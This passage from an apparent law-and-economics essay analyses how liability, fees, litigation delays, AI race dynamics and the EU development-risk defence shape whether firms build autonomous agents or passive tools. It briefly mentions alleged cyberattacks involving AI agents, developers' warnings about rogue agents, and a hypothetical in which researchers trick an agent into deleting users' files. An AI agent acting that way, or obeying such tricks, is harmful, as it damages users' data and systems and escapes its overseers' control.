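Existing surveys show how high such a fee might be. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk under business as usual. For 18 of these risks, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 at 10% or more. A catastrophe meant any event that killed over a million people, cost over $100 billion or did comparable intangible harm. A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year, so for a single risk that would cost $100 billion, the expected harm is about $2 billion a year across the whole industry. The study reports that forecasting platforms broadly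 agree with the experts, but only to within a factor of ten. An error that large could change what a firm builds. In the running example, a correct fee of $4.5 billion for the agent makes the firm choose the tool, while a fee of $0.45 billion leaves the gap at about $1.7 billion and the firm builds the agent.

Trout's fee design creates another problem for anyone who wants to favor tools. He recommends charging for each training run according to the computing power used, adjusted for algorithmic efficiency. That encourages developers to train smaller models, some of which would count as tools because they can do less. But a developer would pay the same fee for a large model whether it sold the model as an agent or as a passive tool. A fee of $4.5 billion a year would leave the gap at $1.3 billion, and firms that can make only tools would leave the industry first, as they would under any equal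 charge.

To steer firms toward tools, the survey would have to ask about each use of the model separately, and the government would have to charge developers when they released an agent as well as when they trained the model. A fee of $4.5 billion for the agent and $0.045 billion for the tool would restore the full $5.75 billion gap. The government would then need to know how autonomously customers used the model, and to update the fee when a developer gave an existing product new powers to act.

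## Lawsuits that take longer than a model generation

The state could collect a fee every year, but a developer pays damages only after a lawsuit. It won't know what releasing an agent will cost until the agent has harmed someone, the victims have won a final judgment, and enough courts have ruled the same way for lawyers to predict the next case. Each step can take years, and the developer may replace the model several times in the meantime.

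In all three cases described below, someone died within about a year of the user getting the product. But harms that take longer to surface may not have reached court yet. If a coding agent leaves a security hole in a bank's software, it may go unnoticed until a thief finds it years later.

### How long the courts take

In the year to June 2026, the median civil case that went to trial in a US federal court took 33.7 months to get there, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile* (2026). Five years earlier the figure was 28.3 months. Civil appeals other than prisoners' petitions took a median of 11.5 months, according to U.S. Courts' *Table B-4A* (2025). A case that took the median time at both stages would end almost four years after filing.

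AI developers release models much faster than lawsuits reach trial. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, or about one every three months. At that rate, a developer would release about a dozen models during the 33.7-month wait for trial. Some of Anthropic's releases were small steps, but even the 29 months between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 were shorter than that wait.

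Few cases reach trial. Federal courts closed 355,243 civil cases in the year to September 2025, and only 1,462 of them, or 0.4%, ended during a trial, according to U.S. Courts' *Table C-5* (2025). A single Florida district closed 148,428 of the total, probably because of one mass litigation, but the share without that district is still only 0.7%. Most of the other cases ended sooner, and a settlement can bring victims money years before a verdict would. However, a defendant bases its offer on what it expects to lose at trial, and victims with bills to pay may accept less to avoid the wait.

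### Three cases and the products they concern

Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, downloaded the Character.AI app in April 2023, according to Legal Newsline. He died by suicide in February 2024, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October, CBS News reports. In May 2025 the judge refused to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds, saying she was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the free-speech group FIRE. The parties settled in January 2026, 15 months after Garcia sued, and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to complete the deal or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Two months before the settlement, Character.AI had stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters, as Setzer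 had, but the app was still on sale.

Matthew and Maria Raine filed *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025) on August 26, 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died. He had used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 earlier that August, but paying customers could still choose GPT-4o. On January 30, 2026, a California judge heard a petition to coordinate the suit with at least six others (Superior Court of California, 2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The case doesn't appear to have reached trial, so any verdict will concern a model that ChatGPT users can no longer select.

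*Benavides v. Tesla* has taken much longer. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a new Tesla Model S using its Autopilot driver-assistance system when he bent down to look for his phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour, killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides and severely injured her boyfriend. A jury awarded $243 million in August 2025, and the trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed. If the appeal takes the median time, it will end in early 2027, nearly eight years after the crash.

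At the time of the verdict, Dockery (2025) noted in *Elon Musk's Tesla ordered to pay $243 million over crash* that Autopilot had improved since 2019. Tesla stopped offering Autopilot in the United States and Canada in January 2026, according to Electrek (2026). So Tesla was selling a newer version when the jury decided the case, and had stopped selling Autopilot in those countries by the time the judge upheld the verdict.

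A product's age doesn't by itself weaken deterrence. Tesla owes the same money whether or not it still sells Autopilot, and a developer that foresees a judgment has a reason to avoid the harm from the start. But a ruling on an old product is less useful to other firms trying to predict what courts will expect of a new one. Florida courts must judge a product by what was known when the firm made it. According to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, the plaintiffs argued that the car should have had limits on where Autopilot worked, a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and automatic braking for hazards outside its lane. A final decision on whether a 2019 car needed those features will offer little guidance on a software agent built in 2027.

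Settlements slow the growth of precedent further. Garcia's case could have produced an appeals court ruling on whether chatbot output is protected speech, but the defendants settled it together with four others in New York, Colorado and Texas, as KEYT reports. In September 2026, Tesla settled a suit over a fatal 2023 Autopilot crash shortly before a jury would have heard it, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). When cases do continue, different state courts may reach different answers. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states that sued OpenAI in October filed separately, although their complaints share long identical passages.

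All these suits concern chatbots or cars. On November 16, 2026, California filed a suit that bears much more directly on the choice between agents and tools. It sued OpenAI after alleged cyberattacks involving the company's agents and models, including a July incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. State court timelines may differ, but at the federal median the trial would start around September 2029 and an appeal would end in the summer of 2030.

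### What delay does to the liability gap

If victims sue half a year after the harm, wait almost three years for trial, and spend another year and a half on later motions and an appeal, the case ends about five years after the harm. *Benavides* will probably take nearly eight. Suppose the firm in the running example expects to pay after six years and wants a 15% yearly return on its money. A dollar due in six years costs it 1/1.15⁶, or 43 cents, today. The liability gap therefore falls from $5.75 billion to about $2.5 billion, well below the agent premium of $4 billion, even if the firm can pay every judgment in full.

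| When and what the firm expects to pay | Liability gap today | The firm builds |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, at once | $5.75 billion | Tool |
| Everything, after six years, discounted at 4% | $4.5 billion | Tool |
| Everything, after six years, discounted at 15% | $2.5 billion | Agent |
| The same, with 5% yearly interest added to damages | $3.3 billion | Agent |
| Half of valid claims, after six years, discounted at 15% | $1.2 billion | Agent |

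The discount rate matters as much as the wait. At 15%, the firm switches to the agent once the wait exceeds about 2.6 years, but at 4% it would still build the tool with a nine-year wait. Investors might demand 15% from a risky AI business, but a careful finance department would probably discount future damages at closer to the rate on safe bonds, because whether an agent causes a catastrophe has little to do with how well the economy or the AI business is doing. A firm that uses one rate for everything, as many do, will undercount its future liability.

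A firm doesn't have to wait for the courts to profit from an early release. The Raines' lawyer told Fortune (2025) that he expects to prove that rushing the product to market raised OpenAI's valuation by hundreds of billions of dollars. This is one side's allegation, but if it is even roughly right, investors rewarded the launch years before any jury could assess any harm it caused.

The last row of the table also assumes that half of valid claims fail or are never brought. Many small losses aren't worth a lawyer's time, and some victims will never learn that an agent was involved. Even under strict liability, a victim has to show whose system caused the harm. Blycha and colleagues point out that current technical protocols can show that an agent had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent. They have some interest in stressing this problem because they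 propose a registry of agents to solve it, but the problem is real when agents from several companies work together.

Halving every claim is probably too pessimistic for the largest harms. A lost file may never lead to a suit, but a $5 trillion catastrophe certainly would. Even if no ordinary claim succeeded, the catastrophe alone would leave a gap of $4.95 billion before discounting, enough for the firm to build the tool. The firm's choice therefore depends mainly on whether victims could trace a catastrophe to its source. Tracing it might be easy after an agent shut down a power grid from a known account, but very hard after an epidemic that someone may have designed with an agent's help.

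### Not knowing which rule will apply

Until appeals courts settle the law, a developer also has to guess which rule will apply to a product it releases now. *Carrier v. OpenAI*, a complaint from June 2026, makes the same seven claims as the Raines' complaint did ten months earlier, including both strict liability and negligence for the product's design. Plaintiffs often plead both, and in these cases neither side can be sure which will succeed.

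Uncertainty can make a firm too careless or too careful. Take the accident from the earlier discussion of judgment-proof firms, which would do $100 million of harm. Spending $1 million on care leaves a 5% chance of the accident, and spending $3 million, the best level for society, leaves a 2% chance. Suppose a firm believes that a court would certainly accept $3 million as adequate, and that there is a 30% chance it would find $1 million inadequate. Spending $1 million then has an expected cost of $2.5 million, made up of the $1 million itself and a 30% chance of being liable for $5 million of expected harm, which is $500,000 less than the cost of taking proper care.

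Suppose another firm believes there is a 60% chance that courts will demand $4 million of care. If it spends $3 million, its expected cost is $4.2 million, including $1.2 million of expected liability, so it spends $4 million instead. If the extra million lowers the chance of an accident only from 2% to 1.5%, it prevents $0.5 million of expected harm, and half of that million is wasted.

The Chamber of Commerce argues in its brief that unpredictable verdicts will make manufacturers too cautious, leading them to abandon new features, including ones that save lives. This caution may not steer firms away from dangerous agents, because a firm afraid of an unclear rule will drop whatever seems likely to lead to a lawsuit, which could be an automatic safety check as easily as a dangerous kind of autonomy. The Chamber and the trade groups that joined its brief represent likely defendants and their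 insurers, and the brief offers more argument than evidence about how often manufacturers abandon features for this reason.

### Reacting before a judgment

Defenders of liability can reply that firms don't wait for judgments. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). It introduced parental controls a month later and, in August 2026, ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger safeguards. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited such measures in its response to the states. Thirteen months after Garcia sued, Character.AI restricted users under 18. Press coverage and political pressure may have mattered as much as the lawsuits, but all these changes came long before a trial would have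 at the median pace.

None of the changes made the products less autonomous. The plaintiffs complained about conversations, so the companies made conversations safer or limited who could have them. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI began rolling out Dots, a system of autonomous agents inside ChatGPT. Suits like California's might have a different effect, because they concern what agents do.

Tesla withdrew Autopilot five months after the *Benavides* verdict, but this may not be a case of liability leading a firm to give up autonomy. California's motor-vehicle regulator had threatened to suspend Tesla's sales for 30 days over misleading marketing, with a deadline in February. And as Electrek points out, ending Autopilot steered owners toward a $99-a-month subscription to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which does more of the driving. If the verdict contributed to the change, it may have helped move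 customers to a more autonomous product.

Investors and insurers can also respond early. A company's shares may fall on the day someone sues it, and its insurer can raise the premium at the next renewal. Managers who expect to leave before a judgment then bear some of the cost while they are still in charge. But these early responses don't cancel the discount. Investors who expect a company to pay $5.75 billion in six years, and who discount at 15%, will value it at only $2.5 billion less today.

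Interest on damages reduces the effect of delay. At 5% a year from the date of the harm, it raises the gap in the example to $3.3 billion, and at about 8.3% the firm would be indifferent between the agent and the tool. But in many US states, interest on damages for personal injury starts only at judgment, after most of the wait is over.

A firm might also have to pay for a catastrophe much sooner than for ordinary harms. Within two months of the *Deepwater Horizon* blowout in 2010, BP agreed under pressure from the White House to put $20 billion into a claims fund. If the firm in the running example expected to pay for a catastrophe after two years and for ordinary harms after six, the gap at 15% would be about $4.1 billion, just enough for it to build the tool. But payment can also take much longer. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989, the Supreme Court didn't decide the size of the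 punitive damages until 2008.

A statute could remove most of the wait for precedent. Suppose the firm sees an even chance that courts would apply strict liability without a new law, and expects to owe nothing under negligence if it takes care. Its expected gap, before any discount for delay, is then half of $5.75 billion. A law that imposed strict liability would raise it to the full $5.75 billion. The safety cases in Aguirre's plan would go further, because a developer could get one approved before releasing a system and so know in advance which rule applied. Courts would have a text to start from, though they would still have to interpret terms such as "significant human oversight".

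Victims would still have to wait for their own judgments. Aguirre's plan, published in March 2025, cited forecasts of a 50% chance that some form of AGI would arrive within two to five years. At the median pace, a suit filed that month would reach trial around the start of 2028 and finish its appeal near the end of that year.

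## Races in which the winner expects to take everything

A developer may expect the race for AGI to end before any court rules on the harm the race has caused. If it also expects the winner to take most of the market, or to gain power that extends beyond the market, it will care far more about winning than about paying damages.

Suppose the firm in the running example believes that the winner will get a prize worth $1 trillion, and that building the agent, whose revenue would pay for the next model, raises its own chance of winning by one percentage point a year. The higher chance is worth $10 billion, so the agent premium rises from $4 billion to $14 billion. Full and immediate liability still produces a gap of only $5.75 billion, which is less than the premium, so the firm builds the agent. It would do so even if the agent raised its chance of winning by only 0.2 points a year.

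Damages also have the least effect in the two most extreme outcomes. A winner can pay for almost any ordinary harm out of the prize, and after a true catastrophe there may be no court left to enforce payment. But a disaster that society survives could put the firm out of the race, which gives it more to lose. Suppose a firm with $500 billion in assets has a one-in-three chance of the prize and counts that chance as another $333 billion it could lose. Its liability gap rises from $1.3 billion to about $1.6 billion. The prize still adds about 30 times as much to the premium as to the gap.

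### How much safety a racing team gives up

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race among *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

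Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which it would have done anyway one time in *n*, so the cost is *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance at

*s* = *μ* / (*en*)

and teams choose full safety if this comes to 1 or more. They take more risks when there are more rivals, when they dislike one another more, and when *μ* is small, meaning that cutting safety helps a team more than skill does.

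The chance of disaster also depends on what the teams know. The formulas give these results when *μ* is 2 and *e* is 1:

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities is dangerous here because a team that learns it is weak cuts safety to catch up. When all teams' capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it keeps only as much safety as its lead allows. With *e* at 1 and a lead of 0.3 over the second team, it sets its safety level *s* at 0.3. AI developers can test one another's products, so they probably know a good deal about their rivals.

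Adding teams can make a race safer. If skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams cut safety, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. With *μ* at 5 and *e* at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

The model doesn't include liability, but it is easy to add by assuming that a winner that causes a disaster must pay damages equal to *L* times the value of success. When nobody knows anyone's capability and *e* is 1, the same reasoning gives *s* = *μ*/*n* + *L*/(1 + *L*). For five teams with *μ* at 2, damages of a quarter of the prize cut the chance of disaster from 60% to 40%. Damages equal to the prize cut it to 10%, and damages of one and a half times the prize eliminate it. So liability can work in a race, but only if the damages are comparable to the prize and the team can pay them. If nobody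 can collect damages after the disaster, *L* is zero and the risk is 60% again.

### Why the size of a shared disaster may not slow anyone

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the threat of a larger disaster won't by itself slow racers down if the disaster would hurt them equally whoever caused it. Two rivals can each deploy AGI first, at a cost *I*, to win a prize *V*. Deployment is safe with probability *π*, and otherwise each rival loses *D*. If the winner takes everything, the leader expects *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*, and the follower expects −(1 − *π*)*D*. The expected loss from disaster is the same for both, so leading is better whenever *πV* exceeds *I*, however large *D* is.

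Suppose deployment costs $100 billion and has a 90% chance of being safe, and a disaster would cost each of two rivals $5 trillion. A firm would rather lead than follow if the prize is above $111 billion. But a firm that leads should expect to lose money unless the prize exceeds $667 billion, and the two rivals together should expect a loss unless it exceeds $1.2 trillion. Tan calls the range in which firms deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region".

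A firm that considers itself safer than its rival has another reason to hurry. If it thinks its own deployment would be safe 91% of the time and the rival's 90%, deploying first reduces its expected loss by $50 billion. This motive grows with the size of the possible disaster, so the people most worried about AI may be among the most eager to build it first.

The argument assumes that someone will deploy soon whatever the firm does. If the rival would also wait, waiting avoids the disaster and *D* affects the firm's decision again. Tan contrasts the result with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which players choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the cost of disaster exceeds the advantage of going first.

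Liability restores some of the incentive to wait because only the leader owes it. Damages would have to be 2*D*, or $10 trillion in the example, to make the leader wait until deployment benefits both rivals together. Tan accepts that nobody could set aside that much and expects a smaller sum to help in proportion. A developer would deposit this sum as collateral before deployment and forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not harm followed.

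The collateral could be smaller than Tan's figure implies. Tan's equation multiplies it by the 10% chance of disaster, as if the firm would lose it only when something went wrong. But a firm that deploys without a certificate is certain to lose it, so $1 trillion of collateral would deter as much as a 10% chance of paying $10 trillion in damages. Even $1 trillion is more than most developers have, and Tan concedes that a leader might forfeit the money in exchange for dominance.

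### Damages larger than the harm

Economists who combine innovation races with tort law also find that ordinary compensation is too low. In the model that Baumann and Heine (2013) set out in *Innovation, Tort Law, and Competition*, *n* firms race for a monopoly on a new product. A firm that works faster spends more and has less time to find defects. If the law makes the winner pay *γ* times the harm the product does, the best value is

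*γ* = 1 + (*n* − 1) × *E* / (*ε* × *H*)

where *E* is the profit each firm expects from the race, *H* is the expected harm from the product, and *ε* is now the percentage by which the risk of an accident rises when a firm works 1% faster. A firm with no rivals should pay exactly the harm it does. With rivals, a firm that speeds up also takes expected profit from the others, and ordinary damages don't charge it for that.

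Suppose three firms each expect $100 billion from the race, the expected harm is $50 billion, and risk rises in proportion to speed. Then *γ* is 5, so a firm would pay $4 in punitive damages for each dollar of compensation. That is about as much as the US Supreme Court seems willing to allow. If each firm expected $1 trillion, *γ* would be 41.

These multiples hold only if the victims are customers, who foresee the average risk and pay less for a riskier product, and if every firm can pay what it owes. Baumann and Heine also note that damages can be lower if a regulator must approve the product first, or if research by one firm helps others. Baumann and Friehe find that multiples above one are needed even without a race, because firms with market power ignore part of what safer products are worth to consumers.

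In the running example, setting damages at about 2.4 times the harm would raise the liability gap to the $14 billion premium, but the firm would need to be able to pay $12 trillion after a catastrophe. If it has only $500 billion, raising damages for a catastrophe would not increase what it pays, and damages for ordinary harms would have to reach about 17 times the harm to produce the same gap.

### What developers expect to win

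Trout collects statements by heads of AI companies who describe AGI as far more than an ordinary commercial product. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has compared it to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects a change perhaps ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution. These beliefs affect what the companies do whether or not they are correct, so Trout doesn't try to settle that question. A leader who thinks the race will decide humanity's future won't weigh that outcome against the damages the company might have to pay.

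The 2026 statements are more direct about competition. In July, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. In September, Amodei published an essay urging the whole industry to slow down together. Both show that people inside the companies think slowing down alone would put a company at a disadvantage, though neither shows that developers expect a single winner. In the running example, even a small disadvantage is enough to make liability ineffective.

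Valuations and spending are weaker evidence of a winner-take-all race. Anthropic's first-day value of $1.75 trillion was about 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, and its spending commitments equal about 13 years of that revenue. Investors clearly expect enormous growth, but that valuation is consistent with either a one-in-three chance of a $5.25 trillion prize or a safe $1.75 trillion share of a divided market, and only the first is a winner-take-all bet.

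Trout argues that for many developers, fear of falling behind outweighs fear of a rare, huge liability. A startup that spends more than it earns depends on investors, who may leave if its growth stalls, forcing it to close or sell itself. Suppose such a firm has a 10% yearly chance of failing because it falls behind and a 0.1% chance of failing because of a catastrophe. A safety program that halves the risk of catastrophe lowers its yearly chance of failing by 0.05 percentage points. If the program also delays the next product enough to raise the risk of falling behind from 10% to 10.1%, it makes the firm more likely to fail overall.

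Trout draws on a model by Evans and Gilpatric in which a firm's level of care depends on what most threatens its survival. A firm threatened mainly by lawsuits may take more care than is best for society, while one threatened mainly by low profits takes even less care than its limited assets alone would predict. As evidence of neglect, Trout cites reports that leading companies rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release. He doesn't expect competition to reduce every kind of safety work, since a company that fixes errors its customers notice will sell more.

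The survival argument fits OpenAI, which is still losing billions of dollars a quarter, better than it fits Anthropic, which has just raised a great deal of money. It doesn't fit Alphabet, which could fall behind in AI and remain very profitable.

Developers may also be wrong to expect that the winner will take everything. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that nobody may be able to monopolize advanced AI if several developers reach it at about the same time, or if spies or independent researchers spread the methods. Customers are also willing to switch between Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes a lasting monopoly less likely. If developers expected to share the market, the extra $10 billion in the running example would shrink and liability could work again.

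A law could also force the winner to share. Tan recommends combining liability with a "windfall clause", an agreement to share the profits from AGI, so that the loser of the race still gets something. If three firms compete for the $1 trillion prize in the running example, the winner would have to give up 55% of it, split evenly between its two rivals, before full liability matched the agent premium.

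### A rule that binds every rival

Defenders of liability can reply that a developer fears slowing down alone, and that a law would slow its rivals too. If every firm builds tools, none falls behind, so none loses the $10 billion that switching alone would cost it.

The running example supports half of this reply. Suppose the firm and its rivals are identical and all face full liability. The table shows the firm's yearly profit after liability, with $10 billion added if its choice moves it ahead of its rivals and $10 billion subtracted if its choice moves it behind them.

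| | Rivals build tools | Rivals build agents |
|---|---|---|
| The firm builds a tool | $2.75 billion | −$7.25 billion |
| The firm builds an agent | $11 billion | $1 billion |

Every firm does better if all of them build tools than if all build agents. But whatever the others do, each firm gains $8.25 billion by building the agent, so they all build agents and earn $1 billion. Applying the same liability to everyone doesn't solve this, because any firm can still pay the damages and try to get ahead. Firms switch to tools only if the liability gap exceeds $14 billion. Under a common rule, however, switching costs each firm little because none falls behind the others. Firms may therefore support a law that restrains them all, even though none would hold back alone.

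*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much a common rule could achieve. In Gan's model, three labs divide their computing power among customers, safety research and research that makes their AI more capable. Faster capability research improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize but raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy all three.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
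|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 75% |
| One lab slows down alone | 0.06% for that lab, 35% for the others | 57% |
| Each lab counts the full risk its research creates for all three | 3.1% | 33% |
| A common rule sets every lab's research | 0.06% | 6% |

One lab's restraint achieves only 27% of the reduction that the common rule achieves. But that rule limits research, and a lab can't pay to exceed it as it could under liability. Gan's model comes closest to liability when each lab counts the full risk it creates. A racing lab normally counts only its own losses from a catastrophe and ignores those of the other two labs. If each lab had to count the others' losses as well, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 33%, even though the prize stayed the same.

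Liability works much better here than in the running example because a 75% chance of losing everything can offset a large prize, while the running example's yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 is too small to do so. But in Gan's model a catastrophe leaves no lab able to pay, so the state would have to collect the money beforehand.

The figures describe a hypothetical scenario. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan sets the rewards for speed so that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research. If speed counted half as much toward the prize, they would spend 8% of it on that research, and the risk would be 49%. If the starting risk were 25%, counting the full risk would lower it to about 8%, compared with 4% under the common rule.

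### Rivals abroad and developers that move

Gan leaves out foreign competitors, which a national law may not reach. Weil, who defends liability, accepts that a strict rule in one country could push AI development into others. A foreign developer would still owe damages for harm it did in the strict country, but victims might struggle to collect if it had few assets there. Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce one another's judgments. Liability would do little to restrain a government running its own AI project, because governments are often immune from suits and officials respond more to politics than to damages.

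If the firm in the running example could escape liability entirely by moving abroad, it would do so whenever the move cost less than the $14 billion a year that the agent adds. In practice it would probably keep customers in its home country, and courts there could seize those customers' payments. Collateral like Tan's, deposited before a developer could sell in the country, would make seizure easier and would treat foreign and domestic sellers alike. The deposit requirement wouldn't affect a foreign rival that didn't need the country's customers.

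How much domestic firms would lose depends on their lead. In Gan's model, a lab one year ahead of a single rival has about a 71% chance of winning the prize. If a domestic law delayed the lab by six months but not its rival, that chance would fall to 61%. On a $1 trillion prize, that is an expected loss of $100 billion. This gives companies a reason to oppose a purely national law, and legislators a reason to weaken it.

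### The lawsuit over a joint slowdown

Developers could try to slow down together without a law, but doing so might break antitrust law. On September 18, 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The plaintiffs, who want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, allege that the companies reached an illegal agreement, mostly on September 12, when Amodei published his essay and the leaders of the other three publicly agreed with him. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress makes a subscription less valuable.

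Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that companies needn't wait for an exemption or new legislation to begin. The plaintiffs will have to show that the public statements amounted to an agreement, which may be difficult without evidence of private talks.

The suit doesn't threaten graded liability. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs accept a company's right to slow down on its own and object only when companies "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". According to Fortune, they also don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. A liability statute would require no agreement among rivals, because each company would respond to its own expected damages. If anything, the suit makes a law more important, because it makes private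 agreements to slow down riskier.

A voluntary agreement is easier to reach if it doesn't address speed. On September 29, five AI developers and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls and outside audits. Gan notes that the accord sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the developers advance AI. In his model, the accord can make research somewhat safer, but every lab still gains as much as before by going faster.

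## Defences for harms that no one could have foreseen

Even a developer that can pay damages and has no rivals may owe nothing for a harm that no one could have foreseen. Many product-liability laws include a development-risk defence, also called the state-of-the-art defence, which frees a producer from liability for a defect that the science of the time could not have revealed. This defence tends to help developers of agents more than developers of tools, because a new kind of product that acts on its own is more likely to cause unforeseen harm than a familiar one whose output a person reads first.

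Suppose both products in the running example are subject to strict liability, but courts allow this defence. It removes 80% of the agent's liability, because agents are new and do things nobody predicted, but only 10% of the tool's, because the ways chatbots give bad advice are well known.

| Expected liability per year | Agent | Tool | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harms, no defence | $1.0 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.8 billion |
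| Ordinary harms, with the defence | $0.20 billion | $0.18 billion | $0.02 billion |
| Catastrophe, no defence | $5 billion | $0.05 billion | $4.95 billion |
| Catastrophe, with the defence | $1 billion | $0.045 billion | $0.955 billion |

The gap for ordinary harms almost disappears. The percentages are invented, but any rule that excuses unfamiliar harms will reduce liability more for the less familiar product. If the defence works equally well after a catastrophe, the total gap falls from $5.75 billion to just under $1 billion, and the firm builds the agent. If it works only against ordinary claims, the gap is still $4.97 billion, and a firm that can pay in full builds the tool. The firm switches to the agent if it thinks the defence has more than about a one-in-five chance of succeeding after a catastrophe.

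### Why the law excuses surprises

The usual argument for the defence is that firms would otherwise avoid new products. Suppose a new medical device would earn its maker $10 million and be worth another $50 million to patients, but has a 5% chance of a hidden defect that would do $300 million of harm. On average, society gains $45 million from the device, but without the defence the maker expects to lose $5 million and cancels it. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) counts benefits to people other than the developer among the few features that make AI a distinct problem for liability law. Insurers also struggle to price unidentified dangers, and firms can't take precautions against a defect that nobody can detect.

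Liability can affect which product a firm chooses even when the firm cannot foresee the specific harm. A firm may know that agents have more undiscovered faults than tools without knowing what those faults are. It could respond by building the tool, or by releasing the agent to a few customers first. A defence for unforeseeable harms removes much of the financial reason to do either.

Critics made a similar objection before the defence entered European law in 1985. The Pearson Commission, a British royal commission on compensation for injuries, warned in 1978 that such a defence could leave the victims of another thalidomide without compensation. Thalidomide was a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects.

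### The EU's revised directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products that reach the market or enter service after December 8, 2026. It counts software as a product, whether or not customers pay for it, except open-source software supplied outside any business. According to DataGuidance's *EU*, one of the directive's recitals says that developers of AI systems should be treated as manufacturers. Victims must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court must presume it if the victim shows that it is likely.

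The directive excludes much of the ordinary harm in the running example. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, and damage to property or data outside professional use. Someone whose agent deletes the family photos can claim, but a business whose agent deletes its customer database can't, and neither can someone whose agent buys the wrong airline ticket. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise says that firms selling agents under their own brand are liable without fault for injuries but not for lost money.

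To use the development-risk defence, a maker must prove that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone, not just the maker, to discover the defect. In 1997 the European Court of Justice interpreted the equivalent words in the old directive as meaning the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, whatever the industry's usual practice.

How often AI developers succeed with this defence will depend on what courts count as the defect. In 2001 an English judge, applying the old directive, refused the defence to suppliers of blood infected with hepatitis C. For a time no test could identify the infected bags, but the suppliers knew some were infected, and the judge held that the defence covers only unknown dangers. By that reasoning, a developer that has warned its investors about rogue agents, as Anthropic has, could hardly call an agent's misbehavior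 undiscoverable. It would do better in a court that asked whether anyone could have found the particular fault that caused the harm.

For software, the defence depends on what was discoverable both at release and afterwards, for as long as the maker controls the product. A maker has control if it can supply updates. Suppose a developer releases an agent in January, researchers publish a way to trick it into deleting files in March, and a user loses family photos that way in June. The defence would have worked in February but probably fails in June. This should gradually reduce the advantage of being new. But if a developer replaces its model every three months or so, as Anthropic has recently done, outsiders may not have time to find many of its flaws.

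The directive's exceptions for updates limit a different defence. A maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but not if the defect came from software or an update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A developer whose update makes a safe agent defective therefore can't escape liability by showing that the agent was safe at launch. It can still argue that nobody could have discovered the fault in the update.

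### Which countries have dropped the defence

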